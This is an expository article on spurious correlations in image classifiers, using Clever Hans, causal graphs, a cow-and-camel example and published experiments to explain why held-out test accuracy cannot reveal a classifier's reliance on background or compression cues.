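# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: failure under intervention and out-of-distribution error

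## How image classifiers are trained, scored and described causally

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to understand arithmetic, spelling, musical chords and the calendar. He tapped out answers with a hoof when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and also when a stranger did so in von Osten's absence. Machine learning researchers now use the horse's name for a fault in image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. A classifier has this fault when it gets the label right by relying on something other than the thing the label names. The comparison is useful mainly because of how a psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, discovered what the horse was doing.

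In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks behind the horse's answers and found none. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes the tests that followed, in which he held up cards with numerals on them and varied whether the questioner knew the number. The horse got 98% of 42 tests right when the questioner knew and 8% of 49 when nobody present knew, so it needed something from the questioner. Pfungst then fitted large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or where the horse could hear but not see him. The horse answered 89% of 56 tests correctly with the questioner in view and 6% of 35, or two tests, with him out of view. It wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort can't explain the difference. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had given unclear results because the horse could sometimes see round the edge. Anyone who counted the doubtful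 tests as "not seen" would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs.

The sign was tiny. After asking, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and they jerked their heads up slightly when the count reached the answer. Pfungst then gave the sign himself at the wrong moment. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, the horse tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

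Pfungst performed an intervention, meaning that he set a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it. Normally the right answer determined when the questioner's head came up, so the two went together at every show. Another hundred shows would have been just as impressive without revealing which of the two the horse was following. To learn that, someone had to vary one without the other.

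Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same thing in a classifier that was very good at recognising horses. It used Fisher vectors, a method of summarising images that predates deep learning. A heatmap of each pixel's contribution to the output highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a text tag crediting their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's output for "horse" weakened considerably. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network with similarly high accuracy on the same dataset. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explicitly draws the parallel with Pfungst and adds that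 the classifier's high accuracy revealed nothing about the mechanism.

### Inputs, outputs and the held-out test

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for brightness and colour. A classifier is a function, f, that takes these numbers and outputs a confidence for each label on its list. Its prediction is the label with the highest confidence. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the top five labels that a commercial service of the time gave to photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" and "pasture" at 0.99 each. For cows on a beach, it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also at the water, got "mammal" at 0.96 and no "cow". These confidences add up to more than one because the service could attach several labels to a picture. A classifier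 that must choose between "cow" and "camel" usually splits a total of one between them. The three photographs illustrate a classifier's output but can't establish a failure rate.

A modern classifier contains millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with a collection of images that people have labelled, and with a loss function, ℓ, which puts a number on each mistake: the more confidence the classifier gave to the wrong label, the larger the number. The training procedure computes the average loss over the n training images,

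(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th image and yᵢ its label. It then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation.

Training favours any pattern of pixels that lowers the average loss, whether the pattern belongs to the animal or to the grass around it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that this kind of training "recklessly" absorbs every correlation in the data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the example of background colour, which a classifier can use very easily with barely any increase in the loss.

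A classifier with enough weights can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on those images is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images. They usually shuffle the whole collection before splitting it, so the training and held-out images come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. Test accuracy is the share of held-out images that the classifier labels correctly. Many developers also hold back a separate validation set, which they use for choices such as when to stop training.

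What a test measures depends on how the data are split. Beery and colleagues worked with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at twenty locations. At ten of them, they used pictures from odd days for testing and those from even days for training and validation. They alternated days because splitting at a single date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and animals, in the training and test data. This is close to an ordinary held-out test. They also made a second test set from nine other locations that they kept out of training, so its images do not come from the training distribution.

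Arjovsky and colleagues use MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, to illustrate a drawback of shuffling data. The original digits came from different groups of writers under different conditions. MNIST's creators mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This makes the test fair in one sense, but it also discards the information about which patterns held up from one group of writers to the next.

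### The causal graph of an image

To say what it would mean to change the background and leave the animal alone, one needs a description of how a photograph comes about. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use a graph much like this one:

```
  object  - - - - - -  background
       \                /
        \              /
         v            v
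             image
               |
               v
      classifier's output
```

An arrow means that one thing helps produce another. The object and the background both cause the image, since changing either would have changed the pixels. Goyal and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on handwriting, in which a person's intention to write a 7 produces the movements that leave a 7 on the paper. The classifier's task is therefore to infer one of the image's causes from the image, which is the opposite direction to the arrows.

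The dashed line means that the object and the background are correlated, though neither need cause the other. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) suggest a hidden common cause, the country where the picture was taken. In Switzerland, a photographer is more likely to come across a cow on a green pasture than a camel or a desert. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation to selection, meaning which pictures end up in the dataset. The graph is compatible with both explanations.

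A structural causal model turns such a graph into a recipe. In the definition by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts: a set of outside variables, which the model does not explain; a set of inside variables, which it does; one function for each inside variable, giving its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the outside variables. Write C for the country, Y for the animal, A for the background and I for the image, and let each U stand for whatever else plays a part. Then a photograph comes about like this:

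- Y ← h₁(C, U₁), the animal
- A ← h₂(C, U₂), the background
- I ← g(Y, A, U₃), the image, where U₃ covers light, angle and camera
- output ← f(I)

Sampling the causal model's exogenous variables once and evaluating its equations in order produces one photograph, its label and the classifier's output. Repeating this many times produces the training distribution.

The intervention do(A = a) replaces the second line with A ← a and leaves every other line unchanged. In the graph, this removes whatever leads into the background, including the dashed line. Whatever leads out of the background remains, so the picture still changes. The effect of an intervention depends on which variable is set. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) uses coloured digits in which the digit influences the background colour. Setting the digit removes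 the hidden common cause, but digit and colour can remain associated because the digit still influences the colour. Setting the colour instead would remove the association.

### Seeing a cow on sand and putting it there

Seeing that A has the value a is different from setting it to a. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a roll of two dice, recording their sum and their difference. If the recorded sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is certainly 0. But if someone writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

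The two operations can even give opposite answers about whether a drug helps. In a hypothetical hospital from the same work, doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people naturally resistant to the disease, who usually survive anyway. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone were made to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. Resistance affects both who gets the drug and who survives, just as the country affects the presence of both cows and grass.

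Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl states that information from a lower layer alone cannot answer a question from a higher one. Supervised learning, the training on labelled examples described above, belongs to the first layer, where *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places it.

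Classifiers are easier to study than drugs in one respect. Goyal and colleagues point out that the last arrow in the causal graph, from image to output, is a program. Anyone who has the program can run it, so they need only a picture of a cow on sand to find out how the classifier responds to one.

For Ilse and colleagues, a true intervention on the landscape happens before the photograph is taken, for example by moving a cow to a desert or bringing sand to a pasture. Editing a finished photograph can stand in for this only if it produces the same image that changing the scene would have produced. They concede that one usually cannot confirm that an edit has changed every feature of the landscape, and the edit may also change features of the animal.

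An intervention in this sense applies to a population of scenes, for example by setting the background to sand in every scene and averaging over the animals, lighting and angles that occur. A counterfactual describes how one particular image would have looked if the same cow, in the same light, had been on sand. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) describes a counterfactual as an intervention applied to a given instance.

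### The cows and the camels

Arjovsky and colleagues made cows and camels the standard example of a spurious correlation. In their thought experiment, most cows appear in green pastures and most camels in deserts, and a network trained on these pictures fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The share of cows on green pasture is 80% in one set of pictures and 90% in another. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) made an artificial dataset based on this example, in which animal and background match at rates of 95%, 97% and 99%.

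The version used from here on has cows and camels in equal numbers and only two backgrounds. Of the cows, 95% stand on grass, and of the camels, 95% stand on sand. Each combination of animal and background is a group, and the four groups make up these shares of the training distribution:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Camels | 2.5% | 47.5% |

As with the dice, observing a value and setting it give different probabilities. Of the pictures on sand, 5% show a cow, so P(cow | A = sand) = 0.05. If someone put every animal on sand, half of the pictures would show a cow, because moving the animals does not change how many there are of each. So P(cow | do(A = sand)) = 0.5, the overall share of cows. Ilse and colleagues state the general rule for their graph that a landscape set from outside carries no information about the animal.

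Two classifiers go with this dataset. Classifier A (unrelated to the variable A) uses only the background. It outputs "cow" for any picture with grass and "camel" for any picture with sand, whichever animal is in it. Classifier B uses only the animal. It is right 95% of the time for both animals on both backgrounds, and its mistakes come from things like the animal being far away or half hidden. Both are simpler than any real network, which will usually use both the animal and the background, in proportions that nobody chose.

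## Spurious correlation in the data and reliance in the classifier

Suppose two classifiers are trained on the same pictures of cows and camels, in which the cows usually stand on grass. The association between cows and grass is a property of the pictures, so it is equally strong for both classifiers, but replacing the grass with sand could change the output of only one of them. Researchers have used "spurious" for both the association and a classifier's use of it, which makes it awkward to describe a classifier that learned from such pictures but doesn't use the background.

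### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, and the two are correlated by coincidence or because a third variable affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable enough that someone could predict the tide from moonlight.

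The same test works for pictures. Write Y for the correct label and A for the cue. The correlation between them is spurious if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) for some a and y, while

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = P(Y = y) for every a and y.

The first line means that seeing the cue gives some information about the label. The second means that setting the cue doesn't change the labels. (Strictly, each picture should keep its own label, since the share of each label could stay the same if changes in opposite directions cancelled out.) The background of the cow and camel pictures meets both conditions. The animal's body fails the second, because replacing a cow's body with a camel's changes the correct label, so the body is a core feature.

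Under this definition the label may influence the cue, as in the coloured digits of Chen and colleagues. Repainting the background behind a 7 leaves it a 7, so the colour is a spurious cue. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use a different definition in *Spawrious*, a benchmark of computer-generated dog pictures. They count a feature as non-causal only if neither it nor the class causes the other. They then call a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. By that standard, grass is spurious for classifier A but not for classifier B, although the pictures are identical.

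The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, since an attribute associated with the label in a dataset does help predict it there. "Non-predictive" presumably means that the attribute doesn't determine the label.

Causal definitions are rare in practice. Bell and Wang went through 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found causal reasoning about spuriousness in 12 of them, or 4%. The commonest complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation fails to carry over to new data. Another 36% objected that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful and 18% that a person wouldn't use it. (A paper could make several of these complaints.)

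Bell and Wang point out a gap in defining spuriousness as instability. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so someone has to specify which new settings count. A correlation may hold in pictures from another city but fail in pictures from another continent. A correlation can also be stable without being causal. If every cow stood on grass for the next thousand years, the correlation between cows and grass would be stable even though grass isn't part of a cow.

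What people want from a classifier affects the causal definition only through their decision about what a label names. Once they have decided, whether changing a cue changes the correct label is no longer a matter of preference. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person posing with a fish, labelled "tench", from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures whose standard version has 1,000 categories. The categories include "scuba diver" but not "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant. If the label were "angler", the person would be the core feature. Grass is likewise a spurious cue for the label "cow" but a core feature for the label "pasture". Deciding what a label names can be hard, as with the texture of an animal's coat.

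### How a dataset acquires one

In medical images, the hospital can be a common cause, as the country was for animals and landscapes. In a case that Bell and Wang take from Zech and colleagues (2018), a network was used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps suggested that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, so it indicated which hospital the X-ray came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was among the patients there.

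Selection can create a correlation that does not exist in the world. Suppose a photo library receives 1,000 pictures each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, so that animal and background are uncorrelated. An editor who prefers typical pictures keeps 950 of the cows on grass and 950 of the camels on sand, but only 50 of each of the other two kinds. In the pictures kept, 95% of cows are on grass and 95% of camels are on sand, as in the dataset above.

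Cameras and file formats leave cues too. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million captioned pictures from the web collection LAION that still had their camera settings recorded. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Birds and kitchens differed in exposure time, and weddings and eyewear in aperture. The subject probably influences the setting, since a photographer at a football match stands a long way from the players. JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, also leaves faint patterns in the pixels that vary with the compression settings. If most pictures of one object came from a website that saved everything at the same quality, those patterns would correlate with the object's label.

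Finally, some correlations arise by chance. Bell and Wang show a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears when they draw a new sample. A photograph has so many pixels that, in a small dataset, some pattern will happen to match the labels. A classifier can use these patterns to memorise individual pictures during training, and this affects whether it also uses the background.

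### A blurred animal in a telling scene

Suppose a photograph shows a brown blur standing on sand. Cows produce a blur like this three times as often as camels do, whatever the ground. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the blur alone would make a cow 75% likely. But this dataset has 19 camels for every cow on sand, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the probability of a cow drops to 14%. Anyone who knew the dataset would therefore do best to guess "camel".

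If the picture is sharp enough that the animal's shape favours a cow by 1,000 to 1, the odds of a cow on sand are 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%. The best possible classifier for this dataset therefore gives the background some weight in every picture, but the background rarely changes the answer unless the animal is hard to see.

Sand is still a spurious cue in both pictures, because changing the ground under a blurred cow would not turn it into a camel. A spurious cue can therefore be useful, depending on how well the association holds in new pictures. Under a definition based on what people do, sand would not count as spurious, since people use context too. Lynch and colleagues accept that people use context, and call a feature "harmful" only if it is enough on its own to trigger a prediction when the object isn't in the picture. Classifier A would fail by that standard, because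 it outputs "cow" for an empty meadow.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is a property of the classifier, so measuring it requires changing the cue and looking at the output. Goyal and colleagues define the Causal Concept Effect of a concept C, which is either present (1) or absent (0), as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where f(I) is the classifier's confidence in one label for the image I, and E is the average over all the scenes that could occur. (C stands for the concept here, no longer for the country.) Take grass as the concept, sand as its absence, and "cow" as the label. Classifier A's confidence is 1 whenever there is grass and 0 whenever there is sand, so the effect is 1. Classifier B's average confidence is the same on both, so the effect is 0.

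The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible when concepts exclude one another. The effect is also an average, so a cue that raised the classifier's confidence for half of the pictures and lowered it by the same amount for the other half would have an effect of zero.

To show why the measure is needed, Goyal and colleagues made pictures that each contained a single red or green bar. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They trained a network on these pictures, then recoloured the bar in each test picture, keeping its position and width, and compared the network's outputs for the original and recoloured versions. With enough training data, the effect of colour was zero. The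 network made the same prediction for both pictures in each pair, so the zero didn't come from opposite effects cancelling out.

Goyal and colleagues also applied TCAV, which explains a network's decisions through concepts people understand. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Its score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for the class. Colour scored 1.0, the maximum, which they attributed to the correlation between colour and class. A direction that separates green bars from red ones will also mostly separate vertical bars from horizontal ones, and the network did use orientation. When they trained a network on balanced colours, both TCAV and the Causal Concept Effect gave zero. The experiment is very simple, but one case is enough to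 show that a network doesn't necessarily rely on a strong spurious correlation in its training data, and that a method based on correlations can indicate reliance where there is none.

### Why lower average loss rewards a cue

The bars were easy to classify because their orientation was always visible and always determined the class. In photographs, the object is often small or half hidden, and in those cases using a second source of information lowers the average loss.

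In the cow and camel example, suppose classifier B gives whichever animal it picks a confidence of 0.95, which matches its accuracy. Its average log loss, where log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence given to the correct label, is 0.199. Now combine its reading of the animal with the background. The two agree in 90.5% of the pictures, and when they agree they are right 99.7% of the time. When they disagree, each is right half of the time. The best confidences are therefore 0.997 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree, which lowers the average loss to 0.083. Accuracy remains 95%, but training would still favour the combined classifier because it lowers the loss by more than half. The Causal Concept Effect of grass on the combined classifier's confidence in "cow" is about 0.50.

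Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a result of this kind for linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. To measure reliance, they keep the background of a picture, replace the object with one drawn at random, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original picture's label. If the model doesn't use the background, the covariance is zero. They assume Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs and labels that depend linearly on the core feature, plus noise.

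If there are enough examples for plain regression to have a unique solution, the expected covariance is zero. But developers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, because it often improves results on held-out data. A penalty on squared weights tends to spread weight across correlated inputs. If two inputs are nearly identical, giving each a weight of 0.5 incurs half the penalty of giving one a weight of 1. Some of the weight therefore moves from the object to the background. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty strength with the lowest loss on held-out data lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still increases with the penalty. Their proof also assumes plenty of data and core features that are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance.

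Large networks behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when none is added. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a random, fixed first layer that has far more units than there are training examples. They assume that each unit applies a non-linear activation function, symmetric about zero, to its input. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network trained with almost no explicit penalty on coloured digits, or on photographs of boats and trucks, still clearly relied on the spurious cue.

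### Simple cues and early learning

Lower loss can't be the whole explanation, since networks sometimes use a worse cue when a better one is available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The simplest feature needed one piece, while the more complex features put the two classes in alternating bands, so a feature with seven bands needed six pieces.

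In one dataset, the simple feature was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Six networks of different sizes reached 94% to 95% on the test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature between examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so they had enough capacity and data to learn the complex ones. Searching over training settings such as the learning rate did not help.

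Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images they made by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their output, even though one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Their theorem covers a narrower case, a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the incoming weights, starting from a particular random initialization with small weights. The data contain one simple feature and one with three bands, both perfectly predictive, and the rest is noise. After a few steps of training with a particular loss function, the weights on the simple feature are far larger than those on the banded one, which have barely moved. The theorem does not cover photographs, and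 Shah and colleagues call it a hypothesis that spurious cues in real pictures are usually the simple ones.

Simplicity in this sense is only one thing that makes a feature easy to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call a feature's overall ease of use its "availability" and how often it indicates the right label its "predictivity". A "shortcut" is a spurious cue that a network easily comes to use. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and the excess was larger in deeper networks. The best possible classifier is a sensible baseline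 because some use of a correlated cue is optimal, as with the blurred cow.

The image experiments varied availability through size. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was the larger shape, even if that colour was the less predictive feature. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than animals do, which may be part of why classifiers use them.

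Hermann and colleagues also prove that multiplying a feature in this way biases a two-layer network with the ReLU activation function, but not a linear network. In the proof, they treat the network as infinitely wide, assume the examples in each class lie close together, and replace the activation function with a polynomial approximation.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the same infinite-width approximation to explain why networks learn some cues first. In this approximation, the network's output is a sum of fixed patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. During training with squared error, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then when training has removed 99% of the error along the first, it has removed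 only 37% along the second.

Lim and colleagues then work out λ for a linear network whose data form round Gaussian clusters, such as one for each group of pictures. Patterns that point towards large clusters have larger values of λ, so the network first learns what the majority has in common. With a ResNet-18 on real datasets, they find that spurious cues are less predictive than core features but line up better with the fast patterns.

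### Memorising the exceptions

A classifier that follows the background mislabels cows on sand and camels on grass. Training still pushes it to fit these examples, and a large network can do so by memorising them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this depends on the network's size. A model is overparameterised when it is larger than necessary to label every training example correctly.

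One study trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture had a better average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. On pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them shown against water and land respectively, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, and no model that fitted all the training data exceeded 57.6%.

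The researchers got these results after weighting the training pictures so that each group counted equally. Without the weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. The weighting therefore worked only for small models, and the experiments do not show that training small models without it is safe.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect by the number of pictures a model has to memorise. In 10,000 pictures of cows and camels, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 500 exceptions. If the animal were misleading or unreadable in a tenth of the pictures, a model that relies on the animal would have to memorise 1,000. Memorising more pictures takes larger weights, and training tends to arrive at the solution with the smallest weights, so it would favour the background here. Removing pictures from the majority groups should remove this advantage, and it did. A large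 network trained on only 3.4% of the portraits, chosen so that all groups were the same size, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%.

The theorem behind this explanation assumes extreme conditions. It applies to a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise inputs that are useful only for memorising. The core feature must be noisy and the spurious one almost free of noise. At least 2,000 out of every 2,001 examples must follow the correlation, and at least 100 must not, so the data must contain more than 200,000 examples. The worst-group accuracy is then at most one third. Without the noise inputs, and with the groups weighted equally, it can be above three quarters. In the simulations, the effect appeared when only 90% of examples followed the correlation, so the theorem's thresholds are probably much stricter than necessary.

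### Margins, and a core feature that never fails

In all of these explanations except that of Shah and colleagues, the core feature is noisy or the spurious cue helps in some other way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, removed both conditions. In their data the core feature always gives the label, so the best classifier needs no other feature.

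Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each consisting of 300 numbers. One number was the label itself, +1 or −1. Another was the spurious cue, which was ten times as large as the label and had the same sign 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. They then tested the model on data where the cue and the label had the same sign only 10% of the time. The model fitted all of its training data, but its accuracy on the test data stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

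The explanation involves the margin of each example, which is its label times the model's score. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The log loss is never zero, and training can always lower it by increasing the margins. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, training therefore leads towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

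The core feature needs a weight of 1 to produce a score of 1, while the spurious cue needs a weight of only 0.1 because it is ten times as large. Using the cue alone misclassifies a tenth of the examples, but the model can correct these by putting small weights on the noise that happens to accompany them. With enough noise inputs, these weights barely affect the other examples. The noise is different in new data, so the correction fails. Accuracy was about 90% on new examples where cue and label agreed and about 30% where they didn't.

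For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature when fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, there are many noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and the cue is large enough. The result can hold with fewer inputs than training examples, so it does not require overparameterisation.

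In both the coloured-bar experiment and Puli's, the core feature completely determined the class and the cue matched the class 90% of the time. Colour had no effect on the network in the bar experiment, but the cue dominated Puli's linear model. Although the correlation was equally strong, the experiments differed in the size of the cue, the amount of noise, the number of examples and the kind of model. Puli's result also seems to conflict with the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models are nearly unbiased. But the classes in Hermann's data overlap, so there may be no perfect separation for training to push towards.

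As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that penalise margins for being too large as well as too small. In their linear setting, with more examples than input dimensions, a model with the same margin on every example must use only the core feature. They report that these losses reduce reliance on spurious cues in several image and language tasks.

Lim and colleagues reply that margins can't be the only major cause. They analyse a linear network trained with squared error, which already discourages margins above 1. If the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k is, apart from its sign,

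π m / (s + π m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and s = 1. A cluster with 47.5% of the data, like the cows on grass, has a weight of 0.32, and one with 2.5%, like the cows on sand, has a weight of 0.02. If s is only 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96. The advantage of the majority comes from the scatter within groups.

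This fits with Puli's theorem, which assumes a core feature with no scatter. Equal margins remove the reliance under that assumption, but real photographs of cows vary a great deal. However, clusters at right angles are a poor model of photographs, since a cow on sand shares most of its features with a cow on grass. In all the theories, reliance depends on how noisy the core feature is, how large or simple the cue is and how many exceptions there are. None of them predicts how much a particular network will rely on a particular background.

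### JPEG settings as a dose

Stojnić and colleagues directly varied how strongly the traces of JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, correlated with an image's class. They combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18, from scratch at each of several values of p from 0% to 100%.

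About 45 classes share each compression setting, so even at p = 100% the setting only narrows the choice to those classes, and the network must use the picture's content to identify the right one. Because the researchers assigned the settings at random, nothing else about the classes can explain a difference between the networks.

The researchers tested each network on two sets of pictures. They labelled each test picture according to the training pictures whose representations in the network were most similar to its own. When the test pictures were compressed by the same rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with p. On the original test pictures, accuracy did not fall noticeably at low values of p, but it fell further as the correlation became stronger. The networks trained at p = 0% had also seen only recompressed pictures, so recompression alone does not account for the decline.

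Another test changed only the compression. For each test picture, the researchers gave training pictures of the same class the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all the others a different one, then swapped the two settings. The gap in accuracy between these arrangements, which measures how much compression interferes with recognition, widened as p increased. At p = 100%, a plot of the network's internal representation of two classes showed the pictures sorted by compression, with the classes almost completely mixed. The general trend also appeared with two vision transformers, a different type of network, and when the researchers tied classes to 13 degrees of resizing instead of JPEG settings.

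The networks trained with a strong correlation between JPEG setting and class also became better at encoding resizing and camera make, which had not been correlated with the classes. They had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel traces in general. But encoding these traces does not establish that a network relies on them. A simple classifier could predict the JPEG setting from the early layers of every network that Stojnić and colleagues examined. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, the setting became harder to predict from deeper layers, while in one trained with a strong correlation it became easier.

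Correlations in real datasets are weaker, at least for compression. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association) and roughly equals p in their experiment. The value for JPEG settings and classes was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression and camera traces. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because the two versions also differ in size and classes, and the training recipes were not identical.

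The natural association is stronger for camera settings. The researchers sorted the LAION captions into 6,238 topics and drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each. In a random sample, Cramér's V between the topic and the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity was 0.255. They chose pictures for the other two sets to raise it to 0.396 in one and lower it to 0.166 in the other. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most affected by differences between cameras and the worst at recognising content. Those trained on the set with the weakest association were the best at recognising content and tended to be the least affected by camera differences. Choosing pictures by topic and camera may also have changed other features of the sets, which random JPEG settings could not do.

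## Why test accuracy cannot reveal the reliance

Classifier A uses only the background and classifier B uses only the animal, yet both would score 95% on held-out pictures of cows and camels. The reason is arithmetical and applies to any classifier whose test images come from the training distribution.

### How test accuracy weights the groups

Write P(y, a) for the share of pictures with label y and cue a, and acc(y, a) for the classifier's accuracy on that group. Every test picture belongs to exactly one group, so, apart from sampling error,

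test accuracy = Σ P(y, a) × acc(y, a),

where the sum runs over all groups. The weights depend only on the dataset. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the pictures, so a classifier that went from labelling all of them correctly to labelling none correctly would lose only 2.5 points.

Now suppose someone sets the background without regard to the animal, choosing background a with probability q(a). The share of each animal is still P(y), so

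accuracy under intervention = Σ P(y) × q(a) × acc(y, a).

Both formulas use the same group accuracies and differ only in the weights. This requires that, within a class, nothing else connects the background with the rest of the picture:

P(I | Y = y, do(A = a)) = P(I | Y = y, A = a).

In the causal model of a photograph, this holds if the country affects the animal and the background but not the light, the angle or the camera. It would fail if people usually photographed cows on sand from further away than cows on grass. A cow moved from a pasture to a beach would then be easier to recognise than the cows already there.

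If a coin flip decides each background, every group makes up a quarter of the pictures:

| Group | Share of test pictures | Share after coin flips | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| Cows on sand | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 95% |
| Camels on grass | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 95% |
| Camels on sand | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 95% |

Classifier A drops from 95% to 50%, while B stays at 95%. A would still score 50% with a biased coin, because half of the animals on grass would still be cows and half of those on sand would still be camels.

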